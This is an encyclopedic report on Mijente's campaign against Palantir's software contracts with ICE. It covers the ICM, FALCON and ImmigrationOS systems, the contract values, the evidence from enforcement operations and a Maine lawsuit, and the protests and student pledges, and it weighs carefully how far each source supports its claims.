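# Mijente's campaign against Palantir's software contracts with ICE

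## The software Palantir built for ICE

Mijente, a Latino and Chicano organizing group in the United States, has argued since 2018 that software from Palantir Technologies helps the federal government arrest and deport immigrants, and it has pressed the company to end its contracts. Palantir's programs combine records from many databases so that users can search them together and see how they connect. Alex Karp, its chief executive, founded the company with the investor Peter Thiel in 2003, and its customers have included the Pentagon and the CIA, according to *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*, a December 2025 Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

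Mijente objects to Palantir's work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). ICE's Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) division investigates cross-border crime such as drug smuggling, human trafficking and child exploitation. It also carries out worksite enforcement, meaning investigations and arrests at workplaces, which critics call workplace raids. Another division, Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), is chiefly responsible for detention and deportation. The two divisions sometimes work together, and instructions that The Intercept (2019) quoted put HSI agents and ERO officers on the same teams.

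For more than a decade Palantir's contracts with ICE were for HSI. Palantir (2022) described that work as limited to two systems: Investigative Case Management (ICM), where HSI keeps its case files, and FALCON, which HSI used for analysis. Since April 2025 ICE has also been buying Palantir software for ERO.

### Investigative Case Management

ICE hired Palantir in 2014 to build ICM to replace TECS, its older records system. EPIC, a privacy group that sued ICE under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) for records about Palantir, wrote that a main reason for the new system was to make investigative records easier to link within and between departments. EPIC listed four parts of ICM: the application that agents work in, a hub that moves information between ICM and outside databases, a warehouse of HSI case information, and a store of phone and other telecommunications records that agents have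 obtained by subpoena or other means.

On May 8, 2014, ICE presented slides showing how it wanted agents to use the system to companies competing for the contract. The Intercept's *Palantir Provides the Engine for Donald Trump’s Deportation Machine* (2017) described the slides. In them, border officers stop a man named Jim Doe in his car and find contraband. They call in an HSI investigator, who searches for Doe in ICM and finds records of his vehicle, business dealings, earlier arrests and earlier border crossings. The investigator uses these records to question Doe, who says he was carrying the goods for a man he knows only as "Caliber". The investigator searches ICM again, finds a record of Caliber's tattoo, and uses it to identify him as Calvin Clark.

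The investigator then creates a case file in ICM and takes the case through court. One slide has a drawing of a person gripping prison bars, with the caption "justice is served". After the case closes, other agents can still find the record and link it to new investigations, so each case adds to what later searches return.

Doe is fictional, and ICE wrote the slides before choosing a contractor, so on their own they show only what the agency wanted. Later accounts of the working system match them fairly well. In a January 2026 notice, *Investigative Case Management (ICM) and Investigative Analytics (IA) System Modernization*, ICE wrote that users connect records on a person across different systems, search by telephone number and address, and link cases through investigators' reports. According to beSpacific's summary, *Inside a Powerful Database ICE Uses to Identify and Deport People*, reporters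 at the technology news site 404 Media saw a recent version of ICM in which users could filter people by scars, marks and tattoos, which matches the tattoo in the slides.

The Intercept reported that agents could use ICM to look up a person's relatives and other personal connections, schooling and jobs, home and work addresses, phone records, biometric traits, immigration history and criminal record. Some of this came from the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Agents could also query a DHS database of foreign students and exchange visitors, and an ERO-run database on immigrants. They could search these sources together. For example, ICE required that a single address search find every type of record with that address. ICM also covers US citizens, since HSI can investigate them for crimes.

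The version that 404 Media saw had hundreds of filters, including race, hair color, bankruptcy filings and license plate reader data. A source told the site that users could combine filters, for example to list people from a certain country who hold a certain type of visa and entered at a certain port.

ICE's 2014 funding documents describe ICM as a system for HSI and do not mention ERO. The Intercept reported that DHS had disclosed by June 2016 that ERO officers also used ICM, including for civil cases, though they managed those cases in a separate system. Palantir and its critics disagree about how much that access matters.

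### FALCON

FALCON was a set of analysis tools that ran on a customized version of Gotham, one of Palantir's main products. It had several modules, including some for trade fraud and weapons smuggling. The three relevant to immigration arrests were Search and Analysis, a mobile app, and Tipline.

Search and Analysis, which HSI began using in February 2012, worked on regularly updated copies of data from other government databases, mostly those of ICE and DHS. Agents could add material for a particular investigation, such as seized files, subpoenaed records, commercial data or the results of internet research. According to DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2017), the software then built an index that listed every word and every string of numbers in the collection and where to find the record that contained it.

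Suppose one phone number appears in a tip from the public, a call log and papers seized from a business. The index points to all three, so a search for the number retrieves them together, and the agent can display the links as a diagram. *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* (The Intercept, 2017) draws on ICE funding documents from 2013, provided by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. ICE wrote in them that Gotham did not keep data sets apart during a search, so a query on a person would retrieve every connected record FALCON could reach.

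In the 2013 documents, ICE also wrote that FALCON users could follow a target's phone activity and GPS movements on a map in real time, and could share information with the FBI and the CIA. These claims are harder to assess because ICE was justifying its decision to keep Palantir as the only vendor, and some of the capabilities it described, including access to more than four billion records, were not yet available.

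The 2017 notice is a more reliable source on what the system held, which included Social Security numbers, bank reports of certain transactions over $10,000, call records, public social media posts, employment histories, and information on victims and witnesses as well as suspects. In the notice, DHS also wrote that HSI staff used FALCON in civil and administrative investigations as well as criminal ones. It said access controls, audits and a governance group of HSI leaders limited searches to law enforcement purposes. But in February 2017, when ICE answered a FOIA request for internal rules on FALCON's use, it said it had found none. The Intercept noted that the agency might not have searched everywhere.

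The mobile app gave agents some of this access away from their desks. According to Palantir training materials that the trade publication Biometric Update described, agents could query TECS, which border officers use to screen arriving travelers, the Enforcement Integrated Database, where DHS keeps immigration arrest and detention records, and a system that tracks seized property. So an agent who had just stopped someone could check for an earlier arrest or border record on the spot.

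Tipline handled reports from the public and from other police agencies. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the FALCON Tipline* (2012) describes the procedure. Someone calls HSI or fills in a form on ICE's website, anonymously if they wish. A specialist enters the allegation, whom it concerns and where it happened, and the record gets a tracking number. The specialist then searches for the people named in FALCON Search and Analysis and in other government, commercial and public sources, including social media, and attaches anything useful to the record. The search might show, for instance, that ICE is already investigating one of them.

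Next a supervisor decides whether the tip is "actionable". If it is, it goes to an HSI field office, and the supervisor can also order a lookout record in TECS. If it isn't, work on it stops, but the record still moves into Search and Analysis, where HSI staff can find it. DHS acknowledged that tips from third parties may be wrong, but said that agents always investigate and verify a tip before using it against anyone.

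### ImmigrationOS

According to an internal Palantir wiki page that appears in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, ICE retired FALCON in late 2022, when it had almost 3,700 active users, and replaced it with RAVEn, a system that HSI developed itself. DHS described RAVEn as a platform on which HSI's Innovation Lab adapts and tests analytical tools for particular needs. By fall 2024, Palantir's staff wrote, RAVEn had only a very small fraction of FALCON's users. That claim deserves some caution because RAVEn had replaced Palantir's own product, although ICE did return to Palantir for analysis software in 2025.

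From late 2022 to early March 2025, then, Palantir's work for HSI consisted of ICM alone. According to the wiki, HSI's leaders then asked for help with immigration enforcement across the agency. In a three-week trial, Palantir's engineers worked on showing officers the location and criminal history of people who already had a final order of removal. On April 11, 2025, ICE expanded the ICM contract to pay for something larger, the Immigration Lifecycle Operating System, or ImmigrationOS. In ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the public notice of the award, the agency wrote that ERO urgently needed three functions:

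- Choosing whom to arrest and making the arrests more efficient, with particular attention to violent criminals, people tied to transnational criminal organizations, and people who had overstayed visas.
- Tracking "self-deportation", with nearly live information on who was leaving the country voluntarily.
- Managing the whole process from identification to removal. Palantir's wiki is more concrete about this one: staff planning deportations would see information about detainees alongside the available space in facilities and transport.

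ICE wanted a prototype before September 25, 2025, and on that date it renewed the contract. ERO evidently had some of the system by then, but accounts differ slightly on how much. ICE wrote in the renewal notice, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)*, that the system was "currently being deployed" for ERO. ExecutiveGov, reporting on the same notice, described the system as already in use.

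By December the Post was reporting that ImmigrationOS was helping ICE track and deport people, citing procurement filings and unnamed people who knew the project. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, had told the New York Times that it tracked border encounters, asylum applications and applications for benefits. ICE and Palantir would not disclose how many people it covers or which agencies supply the data. ERO has had ImmigrationOS in some form since about the fall of 2025, but this evidence does not show that all three functions work as ordered.

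ImmigrationOS also complicates the old division of labor between investigators and deportation officers. Palantir built ICM for HSI's investigators, but ImmigrationOS, a tool for deportation officers, sits on top of ICM and shares its data connections, according to Biometric Update's *ICE advances sole source deal with Palantir for new surveillance backbone*.

### The next ICM, and ICE's Palantir software in late 2026

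ICE has been preparing to replace the current ICM. In a June 2025 notice carried by SAM Daily (2025), it set out its minimum requirements for a single platform for case management and data analysis. The platform would be built around a "lakehouse", a single store that would become the authoritative source for all of HSI's law enforcement data, from case records to media files. According to Biometric Update, the system must also work on mobile devices and offline, serve at least 5,000 users at a time, and exchange data with the Justice Department, border officers and DHS's biometrics office. ICE concluded that only Palantir could finish by its September 2026 deadline. Palantir promised full deployment in ten months, compared with estimates of 18 to 24 months for competitors.

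In January 2026, ICE gave notice that it would buy the system from Palantir without competitive bidding. It is unclear whether Palantir met the deadline. In early October, *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) still described Palantir as "expanding" case management, biometrics and analytics in a new lakehouse. This suggests the work was still in progress, so it is safer to treat the new features as planned.

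In May 2026 ICE also ordered a year of work from Palantir to modernize ERO's enforcement case management system, according to the contract record at HigherGov (2026). If the work goes as ordered, both divisions will manage their cases with Palantir's help.

Deportation officers already have another Palantir tool, called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement). FedScoop reported in January 2026 that DHS's inventory of AI systems listed ELITE as a tool that uses generative AI to help ERO officers extract information from rap sheets and warrants. *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) overview (Feng and Stanley, 2026), summarizes a user guide that 404 Media obtained. According to the guide, officers see potential targets on a map and can open a file with a person's name, photo, date of birth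 and a score for how reliable the address is. Some of the data come from the Department of Health and Human Services and the agency that handles immigration applications. Feng and Stanley think the DHS inventory considerably understates what the tool does, and the guide seems to support them.

ELITE has spread quickly. Five ICE officials told Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, that it comes standard on every deportation officer's work phone. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) cites procurement records showing that ICE planned to buy information from the data broker LexisNexis to feed into a Palantir platform, partly for ERO. Palantir's software also handles tips again, as Tipline once did. The DHS inventory includes a Palantir program that uses generative AI to summarize, sort and translate incoming tips.

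### The contracts

The main ICE awards with a published value appear below, except the 2019 renewals that Mijente campaigned against. The FALCON figure comes from Mijente's own post, *Palantir’s technology used in Mississippi raids where 680 were arrested* (Chavez, 2019). Palantir announced the 2022 renewal in a press release, and the exact sum for September 2025 is in GovContractFinder's *Investigative Case Management (ICM) Immigration OS Continued Support*.

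| Date | What ICE ordered | Division | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Building and maintaining ICM | HSI | About $41 million | The Intercept |
| November 2018 | FALCON | HSI | Up to $42 million | Chavez |
| 2022 | ICM renewal, five years | HSI | $95.9 million | Palantir |
| April 2025 | ImmigrationOS prototype | ERO | About $30 million | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| September 2025 | ImmigrationOS renewal | ERO | $29.9 million | GovContractFinder |
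| May 2026 | Modernizing ERO's case management system | ERO | $86.3 million | HigherGov |

ICE added the ImmigrationOS money to the existing ICM contract, so the contract total of over $145 million that Feng and Stanley gave in March 2026 includes it. AFSC, a Quaker organization that campaigns against Palantir, counted more than $287 million in ICE contracts from 2011 to early 2026 in its *Purge Palantir Fact Sheet* (2026). The May 2026 order, for one year's work, equals about 30 percent of AFSC's total.

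ICE placed the May order under a much larger five-year purchase agreement, worth up to $1 billion, that DHS signed with Palantir in February 2026. SiliconANGLE's *DHS awards Palantir up to $1B* (2026) explained that agencies within DHS draw on the agreement through separate orders, at prices agreed in advance and without a new competition each time. Orders had used about a tenth of the $1 billion by June, according to HigherGov. The software DHS wanted closely resembles the next ICM. Govly's *DHS Blanket Purchase Agreement for Palantir Investigative Case Management System* (2026) summarizes a justification, posted in May, in which DHS asked for case management with biometrics, digital media and unified search, available to the whole department.

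ICE has kept giving Palantir more work since then. In October 2026 it canceled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the system onto Foundry, another Palantir platform. According to Tang's *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (2026), the agency's published justification gave no price or schedule.

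## What the records show about its use in enforcement operations

ICE's contracts and manuals show fairly clearly what agents could do with Palantir's software, but what they did with it in particular operations is harder to establish. Most of the evidence is plans and emails that ICE staff wrote before the operations and that journalists and advocacy groups obtained under FOIA. The rest comes from court filings.

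### The 2017 operation against sponsors

In May 2017, ICE wrote a seven-page plan for an "Unaccompanied Alien Children Human Smuggling Disruption Initiative". The plan targeted sponsors, the parents, relatives or other adults who seek custody of a child who crossed the border alone. ICE suspected some of them of paying smugglers. The American Immigration Council, four other advocacy groups and a law firm obtained the plan through FOIA litigation. The Intercept's *Peter Thiel’s Palantir Was Used to Bust Relatives of Migrant Children* (2019) reported that Mijente was the first to notice that the plan contradicted Palantir's public statement that it did not work for ICE's Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO).

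The plan called for joint teams of HSI agents and ERO deportation officers. When a child arrived alone, the head of the local HSI office would decide how to record the arrival in ICM, and ICE recommended recording every first encounter at the border. If agents learned enough about a parent or other relative, they would send a "collateral case" through ICM to the team for the relevant area, which would check databases and contact the person. Agents had 72 hours to carry out these "knock and talk" interviews and find out whether the family had paid smugglers, according to *Palantir Played Key Role in Arresting Families for Deportation, Document Shows* (Chavez, 2019).

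The teams could seek criminal charges. ICE also told them to make administrative arrests, which are for civil immigration violations. These were to include the people under investigation "and anybody encountered during the inquiry who is out of status", meaning anyone without legal permission to be in the country.

This is strong evidence that ICE meant ICM to lead to civil arrests, since the cases went to teams ordered to make such arrests. The Intercept made a slightly stronger claim, writing that the plan explicitly said ERO used ICM to target relatives. In the passages it quoted, ICE included deportation officers on the teams that receive ICM cases but did not specify which team members would use the software.

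ICE told The Intercept that the operation led to 443 arrests, 35 of them criminal. The other 408 were presumably administrative. ICE also reported 38 prosecutions for smuggling or for re-entering the country after deportation, so fewer than 38 may have been for smuggling, the operation's stated concern. The prosecutions outnumber the criminal arrests, perhaps because prosecutors later charged a few people whom ICE had first arrested administratively.

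In May 2019, Chavez wrote for Mijente that it was unclear how many of the 443 people arrested were relatives of the children. Mijente's August report, *The War Against Immigrants*, dropped that caveat. Its executive summary says ICE used ICM to "track down and arrest 443 family members of migrant children", and the main text repeats the claim.

The records don't support the claim that all 443 people arrested were family members of migrant children. ICE's figure covers everyone it arrested in the operation, and agents had instructions to arrest anyone they came across who was out of status, which could include a sponsor's roommate or a visiting friend. Sponsors need not be relatives either. In the opening pages of its report, Mijente wrote "443 people" and mentioned that agents arrested other undocumented people they encountered. For the "family members" version, it cited The Intercept, whose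 headline contains "Relatives of Migrant Children" and whose web address contains "hundreds of relatives". The article itself gives 443 only as a number of arrests, so the mistake may have begun with the headline.

Other accounts made different errors. Chavez wrote that ICE arrested all 443 "solely for being undocumented", which can't be right if 35 of the arrests were criminal, and Packt Hub, a technology site, repeated the claim. OpenGlobalRights' *When technology facilitates ICE raids that violate rights, who is responsible?* presents the 443 arrests as the result of efforts to prosecute family members for smuggling, which suggests far more than the 38 prosecutions ICE counted. Axios' *Report blasts Palantir for ICE work, Trump ties* (2019) was better worded. It said that, according to Mijente, ICM "was used to target family members of unaccompanied minors", and the plan supports the word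 "target".

It is also unknown how many of the arrests began with a case in ICM, and the records don't measure how the operation affected the children. In December 2017 a coalition of immigrant rights groups complained to DHS's oversight officials that ICE was "using children as bait". Chavez wrote that children stayed in detention longer because relatives stopped coming forward. That is a plausible result of arresting sponsors, but the plan and the arrest figures can't confirm it.

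### FALCON on agents' phones

The reporter George Joseph obtained ICE emails about workplace raids under FOIA for WNYC's *Data Company Directly Powers Immigration Raids in Workplace* (2019). In late 2017, as HSI was planning worksite enforcement across New York City, a supervisor wrote that "all the team leaders" should use the FALCON mobile app on their government iPhones. They were to send the command center their teams' locations and information about "the subjects encountered in the stores".

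The supervisor was preparing staff for a briefing on January 8, 2018. Two days after the briefing, ICE raided nearly a hundred 7-Eleven stores nationwide, at least sixteen of them in New York. It arrested 21 people, according to Mijente. The lines that WNYC quoted do not mention 7-Eleven, but given the dates and the reference to stores, they probably refer to these raids.

It is much less certain that the app led to any of the 21 arrests. The supervisor wanted it partly for communication, and the article contains no record of searches that agents ran in the stores. Two former HSI officials told WNYC why such searches would be useful. James T. Hayes Jr., who once ran HSI's New York office, said agents try to question the people they encounter, whether or not they are targets, and that looking up unknown people on the spot could lead to a breakthrough in an investigation. Claude Arnold, a former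 special agent in Los Angeles, was impressed by how the software linked people through phone numbers and addresses. But Arnold had retired in 2015, and both men were talking about the software in general. Palantir declined to comment, and ICE would not discuss how it used Palantir in worksite operations.

The emails therefore don't fully support the words "Directly Powers" in WNYC's headline. Jacinta Gonzalez, Mijente's field director, went further in the same article, saying that people were being detained in raids "all because of Palantir's FALCON and ICM product". Nothing in the emails suggests that ICE needed the app to raid the stores.

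Other emails in the release show Palantir employees helping agents directly. In April 2017, a support representative explained how to classify a piece of data so that ICM would properly take in records of a seized cell phone. In April 2018, a Palantir employee advised an ICE agent to test FALCON mobile because of the agent's "possible involvement in an upcoming operation".

Mijente tied the release to two operations in April 2018, a six-day one in New York with 225 arrests and a raid on a Tennessee meat plant with 97. It wrote that ICE agents had been told to activate the app just before these operations. The timing of the April 2018 message is consistent with this account, but as WNYC quoted it, the message went from a Palantir employee to a single agent and did not name an operation.

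The records on Operation Mega, a nationwide operation in 2017, suggest that ICE planned to use Palantir's FALCON mobile app on a far larger scale. Mijente and Detention Watch Network, a group that opposes immigration detention, obtained them through a public records request. The operation's full name was Operation Cross Check VII - MEGA. Its stated purpose was civil enforcement, and it targeted "all aliens who are present in the United States" in violation of immigration law. According to Mijente, ICE told every participating agent to download the app.

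Mijente's account leaves unclear whether Operation Mega took place. Mijente called it the biggest "planned" immigration raid in history and gave no number of arrests, but a few pages later cited it as an example of mass raids in which agents "use" FALCON, as if it had taken place. The instruction is good evidence only of what ICE intended.

Mijente concluded from the New York emails and the Mega records that FALCON "likely" played a similar role in all workplace raids. This is a reasonable guess, since HSI carries out worksite enforcement and FALCON was its standard analysis tool, but it is based on only one city's instructions and one national plan.

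### The Mississippi raids

In August 2019 ICE arrested 680 people at food processing plants in Mississippi, in what Mijente's Chavez described as the largest immigration raid in a decade. It was the first day of school for many local children. Some came home to find that ICE had detained both parents, and at least two children spent eight days alone.

Mijente found references to Palantir's software in the court papers. An HSI investigator had submitted an affidavit to a federal court in Mississippi to get a warrant to search a plant belonging to Koch Foods, a chicken processing company. According to Chavez, the investigator described numerous tips, recorded in FALCON Tipline, that Koch Foods knowingly employed people without authorization to work. This is better evidence of actual use than the 7-Eleven emails, because the investigator was telling a judge about work that HSI had already done.

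Chavez's post, however, explains what happened to the tips by quoting DHS's general 2012 description of the Tipline procedure. It does not show that the specialists' database searches produced anything in this case, or how much the tips mattered compared with HSI's other evidence. People could also have reported Koch Foods to ICE regardless of what software the agency used. The affidavit concerned one plant, while the 680 arrests came from raids across the state.

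Mijente's headline was that Palantir's technology was "used in Mississippi raids". "Used in the investigation before the raids" would have been more accurate.

The affidavit also shows how a criminal investigation of an employer can end in the arrest of its workers. An activist told Vice that many of those arrested in Mississippi would count as "criminals" because prosecutors charged them with working without documents. Nationally, ICE's worksite operations in fiscal year 2018 led to more than 700 criminal arrests, and most of the people charged were undocumented workers rather than their employers, WNYC reported. Civil arrests in these operations rose from 172 to 1,525 in a year.

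Chavez argued that the Mississippi evidence further disproved Palantir's claim to have no part in family separation. Whether it did depends on what "family separation" means. The raids did separate parents from children, and Chavez seems to have meant the term in that broad sense, as when she called the 2017 sponsor operation and the 7-Eleven raids "de facto family separation." But the affidavit has no bearing on the Trump administration's separation of families at the border, which is what many people understand by the term.

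### The August 2019 report

Mijente had gathered most of its evidence in *The War Against Immigrants* two months before it published the Mississippi affidavit. Empower LLC did the research, using federal contracting data, ICE press releases, congressional testimony, DHS privacy assessments, news articles and the records that Mijente, Detention Watch Network and WNYC had obtained.

Much of the report is about Palantir's connections in Washington: Peter Thiel's associates in the first Trump administration, early investment from the CIA's venture capital fund, and military contracts. Mijente counted at least 29 active federal contracts worth a combined $1.5 billion. ICM and FALCON accounted for $94 million of that, or about 6 percent. The report lists one $5.7 million award twice and sometimes misnames ICM "Integrated Case Management", but neither error affects the argument much.

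The oldest operation in the report is Operation Fallen Hero, which ICE launched in 2011 after one of its agents was killed in Mexico. Mijente described it as Palantir's first test run with ICE. The stated targets were "transnational criminal networks and terrorist organizations", but 634 of the 1,416 arrests in the first phase, about 45 percent, were for non-criminal immigration violations. The figures come from ICE deputy director Kumar Kibble's testimony to a House subcommittee in May 2011.

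Mijente took the numbers as proof that Palantir had been "a mass deportation tool" from the start. They do show that an operation against criminal networks can lead to hundreds of civil arrests. But they don't establish that Palantir was responsible for those arrests, because the report doesn't separate which of the 634 people agents found through Palantir's software and which they came across while looking for someone else.

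Mijente's material on gang operations is similar, but one piece of evidence is stronger. Since 2005, ICE had arrested 32,200 "gang members and associates" under Operation Community Shield, 13,370 of them for administrative violations. Some of those arrests must predate Palantir's work for ICE, so the total is weak evidence of the software's role. For Operation Raging Bull, however, Mijente cited field guidance, released under FOIA, in which ICE instructed HSI agents to use FALCON to investigate subjects. One phase of that operation led to 214 arrests, of which 121 were administrative. Sixty-four of the people arrested in Raging Bull had crossed the border as unaccompanied children. ICE's guidance for gang operations also allowed agents to arrest people they had classified as having "No Gang Involvement" if those people were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

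### Observers and protesters in Maine

The newest records concern people ICE was not trying to deport. In January 2026, the agency sent 24 teams to Maine for what it called Operation Catch of the Day. Elinor Hilton and Colleen Fagan, two residents who had watched and recorded agents in public, sued DHS in federal court in February. Hilton alleged that an ICE agent told her she would be "on a domestic terrorist watchlist" if she kept coming to such events, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem* (2026). Fagan had filmed an agent talking about "a little database".

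A member of Congress asked Todd Lyons, ICE's acting director, about that remark. Lyons said he couldn't speak for the agent but that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens" (quoted in OPB, *A new lawsuit alleges DHS illegally tracked and intimidated observers*, 2026).

Hilton and Fagan asked for an emergency order to stop the government from collecting, keeping or sharing their personal data. Judge John Woodcock denied their request in March, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026) reports that he had seen no evidence that DHS kept a database of protesters or that the plaintiffs were in one.

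The government then had to hand over records and make agents available for questioning. Two more observers, Carlyn Williams and her spouse, Polyxenia Pantos, joined the suit in April. On October 2 the plaintiffs' lawyers requested a new order in a partly redacted filing, Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026). They wrote that an agent, identified as J.C., phoned Williams to warn that she could end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist. J.C. also gave her a classification in an investigative database, which is blacked out in the public version of the filing. The agent tried to create the same kind of record for Hilton but failed. The lawyers want the court to have Williams's records archived in both ICM and TECS, the system that border officers search.

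The lawyers say that Williams's TECS record caused border officers to detain her and Pantos. According to Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), officers stopped the two at the Canadian border months after the pair had observed ICE agents in Portland, Maine. Kimery also reported that the court records show how border screening can draw on ICE's data about a person.

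Wired reported on the filing the same day. *ICE Is Reportedly Putting ICE Observers, Protesters in a Palantir Database* (McKay, 2026) summarized Wired's article but mistakenly placed the federal suit in state court. The plaintiffs allege that J.C. created ICM profiles of six people, while the government counts eight, so the two sides appear to agree that profiles exist. J.C. allegedly labeled two people "Threat to Law Enforcement, Professional Protestor" and sent their photos to a border officer for face recognition. The agent also allegedly ran a plaintiff's license plate through a LexisNexis database after the plaintiff photographed an arrest.

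McKay reported that a DHS spokesperson called the claim "meritless" and told Wired that the suit is based on a lie, because DHS runs no database of "domestic terrorists". That denial could be true even if the profiles exist, because ICM is a general system for investigations. Lyons's assurance about citizens is harder to reconcile with the profiles, since HSI can keep ICM records on citizens too. In June, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report on a letter from Lyons that civil liberties experts read as the clearest official sign yet that ICE may routinely keep information on observers it does not arrest.

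The government argued in its motion to dismiss that these were isolated incidents, prohibited by DHS policy, and not unconstitutional retaliation. The plaintiffs' lawyers answer by citing a DHS witness, who testified that threatening people with a domestic terrorist designation could be an appropriate technique. But that testimony concerns threats, and the public evidence on ICM entries centers on J.C. The lawyers could examine agents from only two of the 24 teams, so nobody outside the government can yet tell how common such entries are. The headline *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* (Chen, 2026) suggests an agency-wide practice, which these records do not establish. The plaintiffs filed their latest listed argument for the injunction on October 16.

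## How Mijente pressed Palantir to end the contracts

Mijente targets Palantir because ICE can't run its data systems without technology companies. Those companies need engineers, new graduates, investors and a good reputation. Mijente argues that if enough engineers, graduates and investors refuse to cooperate, a company will decide that working with ICE does it too much harm, and ICE will lose tools it can't quickly replace.

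Mijente set out much of this in *Who's Behind ICE?*, a report it commissioned from Empower LLC with the National Immigration Project and the Immigrant Defense Project. Corbett (2018) covered the report on October 23, 2018, in *Tech Companies Are Profiting Off ICE Deportations, Report Shows*. According to Mijente's *The Fight Against Big Tech’s Impact on Deportations* (2025), the research tried to explain how ICE was arresting people in "sanctuary" cities, which limit local cooperation with immigration enforcement, seemingly with information from the cities and counties themselves. The same question led Mijente to start its No Tech for ICE campaign.

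The three groups thought significant change in Washington was unlikely under Donald Trump, so they looked for ways to apply pressure elsewhere. In Mijente's summary, *New Report Exposes Tech & Data Companies Behind ICE*, they called on cities and states to cancel their own Palantir contracts and on tech workers to keep speaking out against their employers' work for immigration agencies. They also wanted companies, investors, consumers and workers "to declare which side they are on".

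The Daily Beast noted in 2019 that Palantir, unlike larger tech companies with consumer products, depended on its government work. A boycott could therefore do little to the company, which left Mijente to press its staff, recruits and backers.

### Office protests and appeals to employees

The first protest, on July 31, 2018, came before the report. Dozens of people went to Palantir's headquarters in Palo Alto, California. They brought Karp and his employees a letter from 14 groups, including Mijente and the Tech Workers Coalition, a labor group. Employees inside would not open the door, so the protesters taped the letter to it. No Palantir employees joined them, according to BuzzFeed News' *Activists Are Asking Palantir’s CEO To Cancel The Company’s Contract With ICE*.

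In May 2019, after Mijente publicized ICE's plan for the operation against sponsors, the Tech Workers Coalition filled Palantir's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with calls to stop working for ICE. The two groups then handed out pamphlets at the company's offices in New York, Washington and Palo Alto, according to a Guardian report copied on News Sniffer. Mijente also led a protest at the New York office that summer, which Vice covered in *Why Protesters Want Palantir to #DisarmICE*.

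Other groups organized the largest protests in Palo Alto. The Coalition to Close the Concentration Camps Bay Area ran the one on July 12, 2019. Liberation News listed Mijente as one of many co-sponsors. The coalition's organizer put the crowd at 600, but CBS News' *Anti-ICE Protesters Block Access to Palo Alto Software Company* reported about 300. Business Insider's *Protesters Block Palantir’s Cafeteria To Pressure Big Data Company* (2019) reported that the coalition brought about 70 people in August to block the entrance to Palantir's cafeteria. Mijente seems to have played a small part in that protest. Its field director, Jacinta Gonzalez, told the reporter she hoped investors would take note.

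On September 13, protesters in Palo Alto covered the office's security cameras with umbrellas and marched to one of Karp's houses with a petition of 140,000 signatures, according to Media Alliance's *Close The Camps at Palantir 9/13*. The No Tech for ICE website later reported that "hundreds" had rallied outside the house. That may be too high, since Paulas's *How Workers Are Fighting Back Against Big Tech* reports "more than a hundred" people that day in Palo Alto and New York combined.

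The best-known objection from inside Palantir came in 2018, when more than 200 employees signed a letter to Karp about the partnership with ICE, according to three people who spoke to the Washington Post for *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019). Palantir had about 2,400 employees in 2020. Mijente had appealed to Palantir's staff in 2018, but the news that year also showed pictures of children whom the government had taken from their parents at the border. These accounts do not connect the letter to Mijente, and the letter did not end the contracts.

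### Students, scholars and conference sponsorships

Mijente took its campaign to universities because Palantir recruits heavily at a select few. It modeled the campaign there on students' efforts during the Vietnam War to keep Dow Chemical, the maker of napalm, from recruiting on campuses. By mid-September 2019, more than 1,200 students on 17 campuses had pledged not to work at Palantir because of its ICE contracts, according to #NoTechForICE's *Students Launch Campaign Targeting Palantir* (2019).

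The students also targeted the university programs through which Palantir paid for access to them. The listed price was $24,000 a year at Stanford, $20,000 at the University of California, Berkeley, $15,000 at Brown and $10,000 at the University of Washington. In return, companies could attend career fairs, hold information sessions and get student résumés.

On November 19, students at 16 universities in the United States and Britain protested. Kesslen and Ingram (2019), in *Campus activists find a target at the intersection of immigration and technology*, credited Mijente with much of the organizing. They also reported that the universities conceded little. Carnegie Mellon rejected a demand to end its relationship with Palantir, Duke said students should make their own choices about work, and two Berkeley professors said their department did not restrict which companies could recruit. However,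 the campaign's organizers wrote in #NoTechForICE's *Palantir’s Now Public, But Our Work Is Far From Finished* that Brown cut its ties after students demanded it.

The pledge eventually reached 3,788 signatures across 38 local campaigns, according to Mijente's *Students Pledge #NoTechForICE*. How much this hurt Palantir is hard to judge, because many signers may never have planned to apply, and signing doesn't show that anyone turned down a job offer. A Duke student told Kesslen and Ingram that some people left the line at Palantir's recruiting table when they heard about the company's work with ICE. But Kesslen and Ingram also spoke to a recruiter of tech executives and engineers, who said that fewer than 10 percent of candidates ask about an employer's positions on social issues.

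Pressure from scholars got a more definite result. Palantir had sponsored the Privacy Law Scholars Conference since 2011. Just before the 2019 meeting, held at Berkeley's law school on May 30 and 31, Mijente released a letter asking the organizers to drop the company. In the text, included in Mijente's *Scholars Tell UC Berkeley* (2019), the signers conceded that sponsors had no influence on the program but objected that sponsoring a leading privacy conference helped Palantir "polish its image". They also called the company's role in enabling Trump's family separation policy well documented, which is a stronger claim than the records of the 2017 operation support.

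More than 140 academics had signed the letter when it came out, and the count soon passed 300. The organizers refused at first, according to Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 49* (2019), but changed their minds within a week.

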